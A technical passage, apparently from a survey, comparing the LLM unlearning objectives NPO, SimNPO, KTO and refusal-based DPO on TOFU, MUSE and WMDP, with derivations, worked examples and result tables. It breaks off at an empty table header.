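A simplified version with one example shows where the logarithm comes from. Under gradient ascent, the log-ratio $h$ falls at a steady speed $c$. NPO multiplies this speed by a weight that behaves roughly like $e^{\beta h}$, so $dh/dt = -c\,e^{\beta h}$, which gives $h = -\frac{1}{\beta}\log(1+\beta c t)$. With $\beta = 0.1$ and $c = 1$, $h$ falls to about −24 after 100 steps of NPO, −46 after 1,000 and −69 after 10,000, compared with −100, −1,000 and −10,000 under gradient ascent.

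The theorem shows that NPO diverges more slowly than gradient ascent, but given enough steps it drives the answer's probability just as low. The theorem does not cover closeness to the retrained model, which is the goal of unlearning.

The assumptions also leave out most of the difficulties that language models present. Twenty questions about one invented author share a name, a style and many facts, so their inputs are unlikely to be nearly orthogonal. The theorem also includes no retain set, so it does not cover damage outside the forget set. *Ascent Fails to Forget* (2025) does include one. In its logistic-regression example, which combines ascent on the forget set with descent on the retain set, correlation between the two sets is enough to make the model drift steadily further from the retrained one. Finally, the theorem applies to plain gradient descent. The TOFU experiments used AdamW,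 which partly scales shrinking gradients back up, so the slowdown there may be weaker than the formula implies.

The synthetic experiment by Zhang and colleagues fits the theory in a slightly harder setting, with 200 forget examples, 1,000 retain examples and a model with one fixed random layer. Even with a retain loss, gradient ascent kept moving the model further from the retrained model on the retain data. With NPO plus a retain loss (NPO+RT), that distance rose slowly and levelled off. It also levelled off for DPO with a retain loss. Both objectives have a fading weight, which seems to account for the stability. NPO+RT still gave the better trade-off between forgetting and retaining.

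### What NPO achieved on TOFU

Zhang and colleagues compared NPO alone, NPO with a retain loss (NPO+RT) and NPO with a KL penalty on the retain set against gradient ascent, DPO, KTO and supervised training on refusals. The 1% task did not separate the methods well, because all three versions of NPO had nearly perfect forget quality but some of the other methods passed too. On the 5% task, only the NPO-based methods exceeded a forget quality of 0.05. On the 10% task, only NPO+RT did so while keeping most of the model's utility.

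On the two larger tasks, gradient ascent failed even at its best epoch, whereas NPO's forget quality levelled off after a few epochs and stayed there. This stability may matter more in practice than peak forget quality, because a developer without a retrained model cannot compute forget quality and so cannot know when to stop.

NPO+RT was also the only method to pass when the forget set grew to 20% and 30% of the authors. At 50% its forget quality dropped to about 0.001. After Zhang and colleagues raised the weight of the retain loss, it passed at both 50% and 90%, with utility above 0.55. They computed these scores on questions from the standard 10% forget set, because only those came with paraphrased and wrong answers of the original kind, so the scores cover only part of what the model had to forget.

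### SimNPO and the case against the reference model

NPO's weight depends on how far an answer's probability has moved from its starting value, which does not show whether the model has forgotten the answer. Suppose the model assigns a log-probability of −5 to an answer it has memorised and −40 to one it has barely learned. NPO gives both a weight of 1 at the start, although the second needs little or no unlearning. After each log-probability has fallen by 40, both weights are 0.036, and most of the unlearning applied to the second answer was unnecessary.

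Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Simplicity Prevails*, call this reference model bias. The team includes three of NPO's four inventors. To test the idea, they split TOFU's 5% forget set in two and trained the starting model on only one half, then ran unlearning on both. NPO's forget quality was 0.47 on the unseen half and 0.00 on the memorised half, so it failed where forgetting was needed. However, the starting model scored only 0.01 on the unseen half, which is odd because it should have resembled a retrained model there from the outset.

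Length has a similar effect. An answer's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, so small changes to each token's log-probability produce a large log-ratio and a large gradient when the answer is long. Fan and colleagues estimate that the number of steps NPO needs to lower the average token probability to a given level is inversely proportional to the answer's length. On the 5% task, NPO's forget quality was 0.81 for the longer half of the answers and 0.58 for the shorter half.

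Simply deleting the reference model from NPO's weight would make the weight constant, which is gradient ascent again. Fan and colleagues instead borrowed from SimPO, a variant of DPO that uses no reference model and divides each log-probability by the response's length $|y|$. The result is SimNPO:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimNPO}} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(-\frac{\beta}{|y_f|}\log\pi_\theta(y_f|x) - \gamma\Big)\Big]$$

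The number $\gamma$ can demand a larger drop in probability, but it lowered utility in their tests and they normally set it to zero. The gradient weight is then

$$W' = \frac{1}{|y_f|}\cdot\frac{2\,\bar p^{\,\beta}}{1+\bar p^{\,\beta}}, \qquad \bar p = \pi_\theta(y_f|x)^{1/|y_f|}$$

where $\bar p$ is the geometric average of the token probabilities. With $\beta = 2.5$, the second factor is 0.99 when $\bar p$ is 0.99, 0.30 when it is 0.5, and 0.006 when it is 0.1. An answer that the model barely knows therefore gets almost no push from the first step. The suitable values of $\beta$ are larger than for NPO because dividing by length makes the log-probabilities smaller.

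| Fan and colleagues' tests | Before unlearning | NPO | SimNPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU 5%, forget quality | 0.00 | 0.79 | 0.99 |
| TOFU 5%, model utility | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| TOFU 10%, forget quality | 0.00 | 0.29 | 0.45 |
| TOFU 10%, model utility | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| MUSE News, knowledge kept | 54.31 | 37.58 | 39.65 |
| MUSE Books, knowledge kept | 67.01 | 23.71 | 48.27 |

The most striking difference in the table, between p-values of 0.99 and 0.79, is the least informative. With 200 questions, these values correspond to gaps of roughly 0.04 and 0.07 between each model's truth-ratio curve and the retrained model's, so both models are close to the retrained one. The utility results on the 10% task and on MUSE Books are better evidence. On the 10% task, the average probability of correct answers to retain-set questions was 0.76 with SimNPO and 0.46 with NPO. In the experiment with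 the split forget set, SimNPO scored 0.70 on both halves and kept more utility than NPO (0.57 against 0.49).

SimNPO both removes the reference model and normalises by answer length, so these comparisons cannot show that the reference model was the problem. One of Fan and colleagues' experiments suggests that length matters a good deal. When $\beta$ goes to zero, SimNPO becomes gradient ascent with each answer's gradient divided by its length. That method had much better forget quality than ordinary gradient ascent, and neither uses a reference model.

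A second experiment comes closer to separating the effect of the reference model from that of length normalisation. Fan and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 model on equal-length sequences from artificial random processes, leaving one part of the forget set out of training. The model forgot the two parts much more unevenly under NPO than under SimNPO. Length normalisation cannot explain this difference when all sequences are the same length, so the reference model seems to cause some of the imbalance.

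Dropping the reference creates another problem, because a fluent model may give a bland sentence a high probability without having memorised it, and SimNPO would push hard on that sentence. The right comparison would be with the retrained model, which is not available to either method.

SimNPO still does considerable damage on harder tasks. Fan and colleagues used the biology questions from WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge, along with MMLU, an exam covering many academic subjects. NPO and SimNPO both reduced accuracy on the hazardous questions from 65% to 26%. MMLU accuracy dropped from 59% to 44% with NPO and to 48% with SimNPO. RMU, the method that interferes with internal representations, left MMLU accuracy at 57% but removed somewhat less of the hazardous knowledge. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that both preference methods work by pushing the model away from its earlier state, which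 inevitably reduces its utility somewhat.

### Where the lost probability goes

NPO and SimNPO lower the probability of the unwanted answer without including any preference among the alternatives. In binary classification, that probability could only go to the other label, but a language model has an enormous number of possible answers. Critics of these methods argue that the probability often goes to a rewording of the same answer.

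*Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters* (2026) shows this with a short calculation. If training lowers the target token's logit and leaves the others unchanged, the other tokens' probabilities keep their relative proportions. As the target's probability falls from $p_t$ to zero, the probability of another token rises from $p_s$ to $p_s/(1-p_t)$. Suppose a model assigns "florist" a probability of 0.90, a synonym 0.06 and everything else 0.04. Removing "florist" raises the synonym to 0.60, so the model still reveals the profession.

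The assumption that the other logits stay fixed is too optimistic. The derivative of $\log p_t$ with respect to another token's logit is minus that token's probability, so an update that lowers $\log p_t$ raises the logit of the most likely alternative most. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) analyses this squeezing effect and shows that such an update always raises the probability of the model's most confident other output. The less likely the suppressed answer already is, the more strongly probability concentrates on that one output.

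NPO's fading weight helps with the later part of this process. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) argues that lowering the probability of rejected responses becomes harmful once those responses are already very unlikely, a pattern that also appears in multiclass logistic regression. NPO suppresses these late updates, while gradient ascent keeps making them. But the weight is close to 1 in the early updates, when probability first leaves the old answer, so it does little to stop a paraphrase from taking over.

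*ReLearn* (2025) provides some direct evidence of both stages. It examined the most likely next tokens of a Llama 2 model before and after unlearning. Under NPO, the second most likely token became the most likely. Under gradient ascent, probability spread over apparently random tokens. A Gemma model, which had started with one dominant token instead of several plausible ones, went straight to the random stage. This spread does not match the theory, which predicts that a single token will dominate. However, the theory describes one update to one distribution, while a real run suppresses hundreds of answers through shared weights.

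*LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* gives an example of a paraphrase surviving NPO on the 10% task. The old answer was that the invented author Hsiao Yun-Hwa typically writes in English to reach a global audience. After unlearning, the model answered "She mainly writes in English." The old answer's probability had fallen from 0.98 to 0.06 and the ROUGE score from 1.00 to 0.20, so both measures indicated success even though the model still stated the fact. One example cannot show how common this is, and it would be unsurprising if a model with no information about her also guessed English.

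Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Preference Optimization Doing, How and Why?*, asked whether training on unwanted answers alone moves a model toward particular answers. In experiments added in a 2026 revision, they ran NPO on the 5% task with $\beta = 0.1$ and no retain loss, using Llama models with one and three billion parameters. They recorded the final model's answers to rephrased forget-set questions. Then, at checkpoints saved every ten updates, they computed the dot product of two gradients, one for the NPO loss and one for the prediction loss on those final answers. A positive value means the next NPO update would make the final answers more likely.

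The values stayed positive throughout training, so NPO's updates kept moving towards a stable set of replacement answers that no developer had chosen. The measure cannot show whether those replacements are any good, because it treats whatever the run ended with as the destination. A paraphrase of the old answer and a harmless invention would both score positively.

Wang and colleagues also applied the measure to ordinary DPO preference training. On prompts unlike the training data, the preferred responses had more influence early in training, and the rejected ones had more later. This agrees with the calculation that DPO first raises the probability of the refusal and only afterwards lowers that of the old answer. NPO has no such first phase because it omits the preferred response.

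Leaving the replacement answer unspecified is sometimes acceptable, because a model retrained without the forget data also invents answers. Zhang and colleagues found that NPO+RT often did the same on TOFU, keeping the form of the original answer but changing the facts. They suspect that the retain loss preserves the sentence patterns while NPO removes the details. Without a term that keeps the language fluent, the replacements can be poor, and even with a retain loss, Fan and colleagues saw NPO answers containing repeated phrases and stray German words.

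One response to the objection is to suppress the paraphrases too. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* proposes two ways to do this. The first penalises the tokens to which the model currently gives the highest probability, along with the original ones. The second samples whole answers from the model and adds them to the forget set. Both still use only unwanted answers, but they require care because the model's most probable tokens include ordinary words that it needs for other sentences.

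## How is KTO adapted to unlearning, and how does it relate to the other two?

Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), as unlearning researchers use it, compares each old answer with an average over many refusals. This puts it between DPO, which compares each old answer with a refusal to the same question, and NPO, which compares it only with that answer's probability before unlearning. KTO may teach a model to refuse, as DPO does, or only to drop the old answers, as NPO does, depending on an implementation detail that the published formulas don't specify.

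### Learning from unpaired feedback

Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) designed KTO for feedback that does not come in pairs. DPO cannot use a thumbs-down on a single response, because the user has not identified a better one. KTO needs only a label on each response, desirable or undesirable.

KTO is named after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory holds that people judge uncertain outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point, and feel losses more strongly than gains. In the formula they fitted to the median person in 1992, a gain of \$100 has a value of $100^{0.88} \approx 58$, while a loss of \$100 has a value of about −129.

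KTO applies the same idea to a response's log-ratio, $h_\theta(y)$. It replaces the power of 0.88 with a sigmoid, because the exponent makes training numerically unstable. The value of a response is

$$v(y) = \begin{cases}\lambda_D\,\sigma\big(\beta\,[h_\theta(y) - z_0]\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is desirable}\\[2pt] \lambda_U\,\sigma\big(\beta\,[z_0 - h_\theta(y)]\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is undesirable}\end{cases}$$

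and the loss is the average of $\lambda_y - v(y)$, where $\lambda_y$ is $\lambda_D$ or $\lambda_U$ depending on the label. These two numbers set how much good and bad examples count, and both are 1 by default.

The reference point $z_0$ is the KL divergence between the current model and the reference model. If training makes a good response more likely through a crude change that also affects the model's other outputs, the divergence rises too and the loss hardly improves. To reduce the loss substantially, the model has to learn what is specifically good about the response.

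Calculating this divergence properly would require sampling new responses from the model at every step, which is slow. Ethayarajh and colleagues instead take a small batch of $m$ examples, pair each prompt with the response to the next one, and average the log-ratios of these mismatched pairs:

$$\hat z_0 = \max\Big(0,\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \big[\log\pi_\theta(y_{i+1}|x_i) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{i+1}|x_i)\big]\Big)$$

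where the last prompt takes the first response. If three mismatched pairs have log-ratios of 1.5, −0.5 and 0.5, the estimate is 0.5. If they have −3, −1 and −2, the average is −2 and the estimate is clamped to zero, since a real KL divergence is never negative. Training does not pass gradients through $\hat z_0$. The estimate shifts the point at which the loss levels off, but no update tries to change it.

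Ethayarajh and colleagues found that KTO matched or exceeded DPO on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. KTO still outperformed DPO on a seven-billion-parameter Llama model after they discarded up to 90% of the desirable examples. That result makes KTO look promising for unlearning, where a developer always has the unwanted answers but may have no good replacements.

The recommended settings for KTO give desirable examples between 1 and 1.5 times the total weight of undesirable ones. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that putting more weight on the undesirable side may work better for tasks such as preventing toxic output. Unlearning goes further and uses no desirable examples at all, a case they did not test.

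### The unlearning version

Zhang and colleagues used KTO as a baseline for NPO in 2024, with what they call a slightly different objective:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KTO}} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(z_{\text{ref}} - \beta h_\theta(y_f)\big)\Big], \qquad z_{\text{ref}} = \beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big)\big]$$

Both averages are taken over the forget set. The adapted loss drops the desirable half of the original and adds a logarithm in front of the sigmoid.

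The logarithm changes which responses get the largest gradient weight. In the original loss, the weight for an undesirable response is proportional to $\sigma(u)\,(1-\sigma(u))$, where $u = \beta[h_\theta(y) - z_0]$. This is largest when the response is at the reference point and shrinks on both sides. The original KTO therefore has little effect on an undesirable response that stays far above the reference point or has already become unlikely. Ethayarajh and colleagues see this as useful for human feedback, because a response that is very hard to learn from may be mislabelled.

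A forget set has no such labelling noise, since the developer wants to remove every answer in it. With the logarithm, the weight is $2\sigma(u)$, which fades only as the old answer drops below the reference point, so the logarithm seems the better choice for unlearning. In preference training, the same change lowered scores by 9.4 points on BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning tasks) and by 11.0 points on GSM8K (school mathematics problems). Those tests measured reasoning after preference training, so they are weak evidence about forgetting.

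The larger departure is in how Zhang and colleagues estimate the reference point. They average the log-ratios of "I don't know" answers to forget-set questions, treating these answers as unrelated outputs. This average can be very far from the actual divergence, which weights each response by how often the current model gives it. In the earlier example, a refusal's log-probability rises from −60 to −20, so its log-ratio is 40 and the refusal-based estimate would also be 40. But the model still gives that refusal only about twice in a billion attempts, so it adds roughly 0.00000008 to the actual divergence.

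Ethayarajh and colleagues chose mismatched responses partly to avoid this problem. They argue that responses picked as typical good or bad examples have unusually large log-ratios, and a stock refusal is that kind of response.

### One formula for all three methods

Let $\bar h_{\text{idk}}$ be the average log-ratio of the refusals. With the refusal-based estimate, $z_{\text{ref}}$ equals $\beta\bar h_{\text{idk}}$, and the KTO loss takes the same form as NPO and DPO with the $2/\beta$ scaling:

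$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,z - h_\theta(y_f)\,]\big)\Big]$$

The three methods differ only in the value of $z$ and in whether training can change it.

| Method | Value of $z$ | Do gradients pass through $z$? |
|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0 | No, it is constant |
| DPO | Log-ratio of the refusal to the same question | Yes |
| KTO for unlearning | Average log-ratio of refusals across questions | Not stated |

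The averaging matters when the log-ratios of some refusals have risen more than others. Suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and the forget set has two questions, both with old answers still at a log-ratio of 0. One refusal has a log-ratio of 80 and the other has 0. DPO gives the first old answer a weight of 0.0007 and the second a weight of 1, so training continues on the second question, where the model has learned nothing. KTO uses the average of 40 for both questions and gives each old answer a weight of 0.036, so training nearly stops on both even though only one refusal has become more likely. In practice, a model probably learns refusals to similar questions at similar rates, in which case the two losses behave much alike.

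NPO corresponds to setting KTO's reference point to zero, a shortcut that Ethayarajh and colleagues allow in the original method. They recommend it when the reference model has already been fine-tuned on the desirable responses, because the estimated divergence then quickly approaches zero anyway. On TOFU, the reference model has been fine-tuned on the answers to be unlearned, which is nearly the opposite situation.

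Even so, the original estimator would probably give zero on TOFU too. It would pair a question about one forgotten author with an answer about another. Training makes all of these answers less likely, and Ethayarajh and colleagues note that a model may learn to avoid an undesirable response whatever the prompt. The mismatched log-ratios would then be negative on average, and the clamp would return zero. With that estimator, the unlearning version of KTO would be equivalent to NPO for most of the run, so it is a distinct method because it uses refusals.

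### Whether training raises the refusals

For the KTO loss, the weight on an old answer is $w = 2\sigma\big(\beta[h_\theta(y_f) - \bar h_{\text{idk}}]\big)$. If gradients pass through the average, the full gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{KTO}} = \mathbb{E}\big[w\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_f|x)\big] - \mathbb{E}[w]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_{\text{idk}}|x)\big]$$

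The second term raises the probability of the refusals, as in DPO. If the software blocks gradients through the average, as in the original KTO, the second term disappears, leaving NPO's gradient with a different weight.

Suppose $\beta = 0.1$, the refusals have an average log-ratio of +40, and the old answers still have a log-ratio of 0. The weight is then $2\sigma(-4) = 0.036$, and the loss has dropped from 13.86 to 0.36.

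- **Gradients pass through the average.** Training itself has raised the refusals and has now nearly stopped, with the old answers still in place. This is the same failure as in DPO.
- **Gradients do not pass through the average.** The loss contains nothing that directly raises refusals, so an increase of 40 could only be a side effect of lowering the old answers. If it does happen, forgetting still nearly stops, because the weight is the same 0.036.

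With blocked gradients, refusals could just as well become less likely during training. Zhang and colleagues don't mention clamping the average, so it could then turn negative and weaken the limit on forgetting.

| Average log-ratio of refusals | Log-ratio of an old answer | KTO weight | NPO weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| +40 | 0 | 0.036 | 1 |
| +40 | −40 | 0.0007 | 0.036 |
| −40 | 0 | 1.96 | 1 |
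| −40 | −40 | 1 | 0.036 |

In the last row, the refusals and the old answer have fallen by the same amount. NPO's weight is now close to zero, but KTO's is the same as it was at the start. If the refusals and the old answer keep falling together, KTO's weight stays at 1 and the method is gradient ascent, with the same risk of collapse. Clamping the average at zero would prevent this, because KTO would then have the same weight as NPO whenever the average was negative.

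Zhang and colleagues do not specify whether gradients pass through the average. Zhou, Zytko and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten*, repeat the formula and say that adding the "I don't know" response aligns unlearning more closely with human preferences. That description would fit a loss that trains the model to refuse, but they do not say how they handle the gradient either. Someone who adapted an implementation of the original KTO would probably have kept the gradient blocked. Whether it is blocked matters more for excessive ignorance than any other difference between KTO and DPO.

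### Results on TOFU

Zhang and colleagues tested KTO and KTO with a retain loss (KTO+RT) at $\beta = 0.1$. Neither reached a forget quality of 0.05 on any task larger than the 1% one. They describe DPO and supervised training on refusals as prone to excessive ignorance, but do not say this of KTO.

The most detailed figures come from *RKLD* (Wang, Zi and colleagues, 2024), which introduces a distillation method for unlearning and uses KTO as one of its baselines. The paper was published in 2025 as *Balancing Forget Quality and Model Utility*. Its experiments use the same model, number of epochs and learning rate as Zhang and colleagues. The last three columns below give ROUGE-L recall, which is close to zero when a model refuses.

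| Task | Method | Forget quality | Model utility | Forget set | Retain set | World facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | DPO | 0.16 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.26 | 0.66 |
| 1% | KTO | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.86 |
| 1% | KTO+RT | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.53 | 0.87 |
| 5% | DPO | 1.8 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| 5% | KTO | 1.9 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.83 |
| 5% | KTO+KL | 4.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.81 |
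| 5% | KTO+RT | 3.6 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.61 | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| 10% | DPO | 9.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| 10% | KTO | 4.8 × 10⁻¹² | 0.57 | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.86 |
| 10% | KTO+KL | 1.6 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.87 |
| 10% | KTO+RT | 0.042 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.78 |

KTO passed the 1% task and failed the 5% and 10% tasks. On the 5% task, the p-value corresponds to a gap of about 0.32 between the truth-ratio curves. A gap that large would also have failed the 1% task, so the size of the forget set does not explain the failure. After unlearning, the old answers had an average probability of 0.006 on the 1% task, 0.49 on the 5% task and 0.61 on the 10% task.

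Wang, Zi and colleagues write that models trained with preference methods, including KTO, tend to answer "I do not know" while retaining the content. Their figures support this for DPO, but for KTO they support only the claim that the content remains. On the 5% task, KTO scored 0.83 on world facts and 0.90 on questions about real authors, which a model that refused most questions could not do. DPO scored 0.01 on the same questions about real authors.

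The KTO model could still be refusing some questions about the other invented authors unnecessarily. On the 5% task, it gave correct answers to retain-set questions an average probability of 0.71, yet its ROUGE was only 0.40. NPO on the 1% task had a lower probability (0.54) and a higher ROUGE (0.53). A model that answered some questions correctly and refused others would produce this mismatch, but so would one that often gave wrong answers. Wang, Zi and colleagues print sample answers from several methods but none from KTO, and they do not count refusals.

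KTO+RT on the 10% task looks more like collapse than refusal. It gave correct retain-set answers a probability of 0.03, whereas DPO produces refusals but still gave those answers 0.41. The low value is surprising because KTO without a retain loss kept the probability at 0.70. However, each row reports the epoch at which forget quality first peaked, so the rows for KTO and KTO+RT may come from quite different stages of training.

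The table also contains errors, which is a reason for caution. It gives DPO with a KL penalty a utility of 0.51 on the 5% task. Utility is the harmonic mean of nine scores, so it cannot exceed nine times the smallest. One of the scores here is 0.018, which limits utility to about 0.16. Four scores for supervised training on refusals also match, to four decimal places, those for gradient ascent on a different task. The KTO rows have no obvious errors of this kind.

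Zhou and colleagues provide a partial check on a second model. They report results on the 5% task with and without a retain loss. Their utility score starts at 0.76 for Llama 2 7B and 0.63 for Llama 3.2 3B.

| Model | Method | Forget quality | Model utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7B | KTO | 0.00 | 0.68 |
| Llama 2, 7B | KTO+RT | 0.00 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | KTO | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | KTO+RT | 0.07 | 0.00 |

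On the larger model, KTO again preserved most of the model's utility but failed to forget. On the smaller model, it passed the forgetting test, but utility fell to 0.00, and adding the retain loss did not help. This collapse is not evidence of excessive ignorance, because NPO and gradient ascent without a retain loss also had a utility of 0.00 on that model, and neither trains refusals. On the 10% task, forget quality was close to zero on both models.

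Zhou and colleagues also applied each loss only to the words ChatGPT had marked as carrying the unwanted facts. This raised KTO's forget quality on the smaller model from 0.09 to 0.98, but its utility reached only 0.14. On the larger model, the same change cut the utility of KTO+RT from 0.73 to 0.08 and barely improved forgetting.

An unclamped reference point could explain why KTO barely forgets in some runs and badly damages the model in others. If refusals become more likely during training, the weight drops early and the model keeps its old answers, but if refusals become less likely, the weight stays high and training resembles gradient ascent. This is a guess, since none of the three papers reports the average log-ratio of refusals during training, which would test it directly.

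None of them reports tuning KTO either, and each uses it as a baseline for a new method. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that the best settings for DPO do not necessarily suit KTO, and that the learning rate matters more than any other setting. They recommend a $\beta$ below 0.1 for a model already fine-tuned on the same data and above 0.1 for a model that already performs very well, such as a tuned chat model. Both recommendations could apply to the Llama 2 model in these TOFU experiments, which is a chat model fine-tuned on the forget set.

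## Why do models trained to say "I don't know" refuse too much?

A model shows excessive ignorance when it refuses a question outside the forget set or claims not to know the answer. This differs from an ordinary loss of knowledge because the model may still assign the right answer a high probability but never output it. Supervised training on refusals and DPO with a refusal as the preferred response can both cause this failure, because they make a stock reply more likely.

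Zhang and colleagues reported in 2024 that their models trained with these two objectives tended to reply "I don't know" to commonsense questions. They thought a developer might tolerate this if the only aim was to block certain content. But it defeats the stronger aim of matching the retrained model, since there is no reason to expect that model to reply this way to commonsense questions.

### Refusals spread between similar questions

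Yuan and colleagues attribute the excessive refusals to the similarity between the forget and retain sets. In TOFU, both consist of short questions about invented authors, so an update that changes the model's response to one question tends to change its responses to the others.

The effect of unlearning on retain-set questions depends on the objective. NPO and gradient ascent lower the probability of forget-set answers, which also lowers the probability of correct answers on the retain set. Training on refusals makes refusals more likely after forget-set questions, and therefore also after retain-set questions, but the correct retain-set answers lose much less probability.

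The results on the 5% task show the difference. All three methods below include a retain loss. The probability is an average over the tokens of each correct answer.

| Method | Probability of correct answers, retain set | ROUGE, retain set | ROUGE, world facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.32 | 0.53 | 0.91 |
| Supervised training on refusals | 0.74 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| DPO with refusals | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.27 |

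Judging by the models' outputs, NPO did by far the least damage to the retain set, even though it did the most by probability alone.

Yuan and colleagues also plotted the supervised run over the course of training. ROUGE fell at nearly the same rate on the retain and forget sets, while the probabilities of the original answers changed far less. By the end, ROUGE was 0.013 on the retain set and 0.014 on the forget set, so the model was answering questions about authors it should still discuss no better than questions about authors it should forget.

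The world-facts questions give cleaner evidence that the knowledge was still there. Yuan and colleagues score probability on these as in a multiple-choice test, dividing the correct option's probability by the total for all the options. If refusals become more likely and every option loses probability in proportion, this share stays the same. After supervised training on refusals, the share was 0.45 on the 1% task and 0.44 on the 5% task, but ROUGE was 0.87 and 0.00 respectively. The model from the 5% task favoured the correct options almost as strongly as the model from the 1% task, but it gave none of the expected answers, even when asked where to find the Eiffel Tower.

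A first-order calculation suggests why refusals spread so easily. Suppose the model takes one small step of plain gradient descent, with learning rate $\eta$, towards refusing a forget-set question $x_f$. The log-probability of the same refusal after a retain-set question $x_r$ then changes by about

$$\eta\;\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_{\text{idk}}|x_r)\cdot\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_{\text{idk}}|x_f)$$

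Both gradients are for the same words, so if the model also represents the two questions similarly, the gradients point in similar directions and their inner product is large. An NPO update has less in common with the retain set because it lowers the probability of an answer whose facts are specific to one author.

Repetition probably makes this worse. Yuan and colleagues draw their refusals from 100 templates, and the 5% task has 200 questions. Over five epochs, the model therefore trains on each template about ten times on average, following questions that differ mainly in their details.

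A stock refusal does not depend on the question and looks nothing like the model's usual answer, so Mekala and colleagues argue that learning it requires more drastic changes to the weights. This explanation is about the size of the update, while Yuan and colleagues' is about which other questions the update affects, so both could be true.

### How far the refusals reach

If similarity drives the spread of refusals, they should appear on the retain set before general knowledge questions. Results on the smallest task fit this prediction. The table gives ROUGE scores after supervised training on refusals with a retain loss.

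| Task | Forget set | Retain set | Real authors | World facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.47 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| 5% | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

On the 1% task, the model could no longer answer the forget-set questions or many of the questions about other invented authors, but it still answered questions about real authors and world facts well. On the 5% task, it answered almost nothing correctly.

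The 10% task fits this pattern less well, because the model did best on the retain set, which most resembles the forget set. The retain loss probably explains this. It trains the model on answers about invented authors but not on questions about real authors or world facts, so any recovery should start with questions about the invented authors.

By then the model seems to have learned to refuse short factual questions in general, except where the retain loss trains it to answer. Yuan and colleagues suspected that question format had a similar effect when several methods lowered trivia scores in their experiment on unlearning facts about real people.

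A larger forget set also means more training updates. With batches of 32 and five epochs, the 1% task takes at most ten updates, the 5% task about 30 and the 10% task about 60. These results therefore cannot separate the effect of more questions to refuse from that of more updates.

The same caution applies to DPO's good result on the 1% task, where ROUGE on the retain set was 0.89. The model had not yet learned to refuse reliably, since ROUGE on the forget set was still 0.36 and the old answers had an average probability of 0.84. When Yuan and colleagues made ten such removals in sequence, DPO's utility fell to nearly zero at one point, even with a retain loss.

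### One token can switch the whole reply

A model can give a correct answer a high average probability and still refuse. The following example uses invented numbers to show how this happens.

Suppose the correct answer to a retain-set question has 20 tokens. Before unlearning, the model gives the first token a probability of 0.9 and each of the others 0.95. Training on refusals lowers the first token's probability to 0.3 and doesn't change the others. It also raises the probability of "I", the token that opens a refusal, to 0.6.

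| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First token of the correct answer | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| Each of the other 19 tokens | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| "I" as the first token | 0.02 | 0.60 |
| Average token probability | 0.948 | 0.918 |
| Geometric average, as in TOFU | 0.947 | 0.897 |
| Probability of the whole answer | 0.34 | 0.11 |

Greedy decoding outputs the most probable next token, so the model now begins with "I" and probably continues with "don't know". ROUGE drops to around zero, while the average token probability falls by only 0.03. TOFU's geometric average falls slightly more, but still too little to signal a problem.

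The average stays high because researchers measure the probability of each token after giving the model the correct answer up to that point. The 19 values of 0.95 therefore apply only if the model starts the answer correctly, which it no longer does under greedy decoding.

Greedy decoding also makes the change look more abrupt than it is. If the model sampled its first token, it would still begin the correct answer 30% of the time. If the 0.6 probability of refusal were split evenly over three openings, each would have only 0.2, so greedy decoding would still produce the correct answer even though 60% of samples would begin a refusal. ROUGE on greedy outputs can therefore show no sign of excessive ignorance in its early stages and then drop suddenly.

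The example explains only part of the drop in the 5% run. The average probability on the retain set was 0.74, compared with 0.94 after the same method on the 1% task, and a single token out of 20 can lower the average by at most 0.05. Later tokens must have lost probability too. Yuan and colleagues write that refusal training has little effect on the original answers, which is fair in comparison with NPO but understates the damage.

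"Catastrophic forgetting" is a poor name for this problem, because much of what a model that refuses too much appears to have forgotten is still in its probabilities. *Distribution Preference Optimization* (Qin, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for models that favour refusals even on retain-set questions.

### Two reports of the same baseline disagree

Published results disagree on whether DPO with refusals fails on every large forget set, though the similarity between questions suggests it should. Qin and colleagues propose a method that applies preferences to next-token distributions instead of whole responses, and their baseline is DPO with a retain loss. That baseline is nominally the same objective as Mekala and colleagues' IdkPO, and both papers start from a model with a TOFU utility of 0.62.

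| | 1% task | 5% task | 10% task |
|---|---|---|---|
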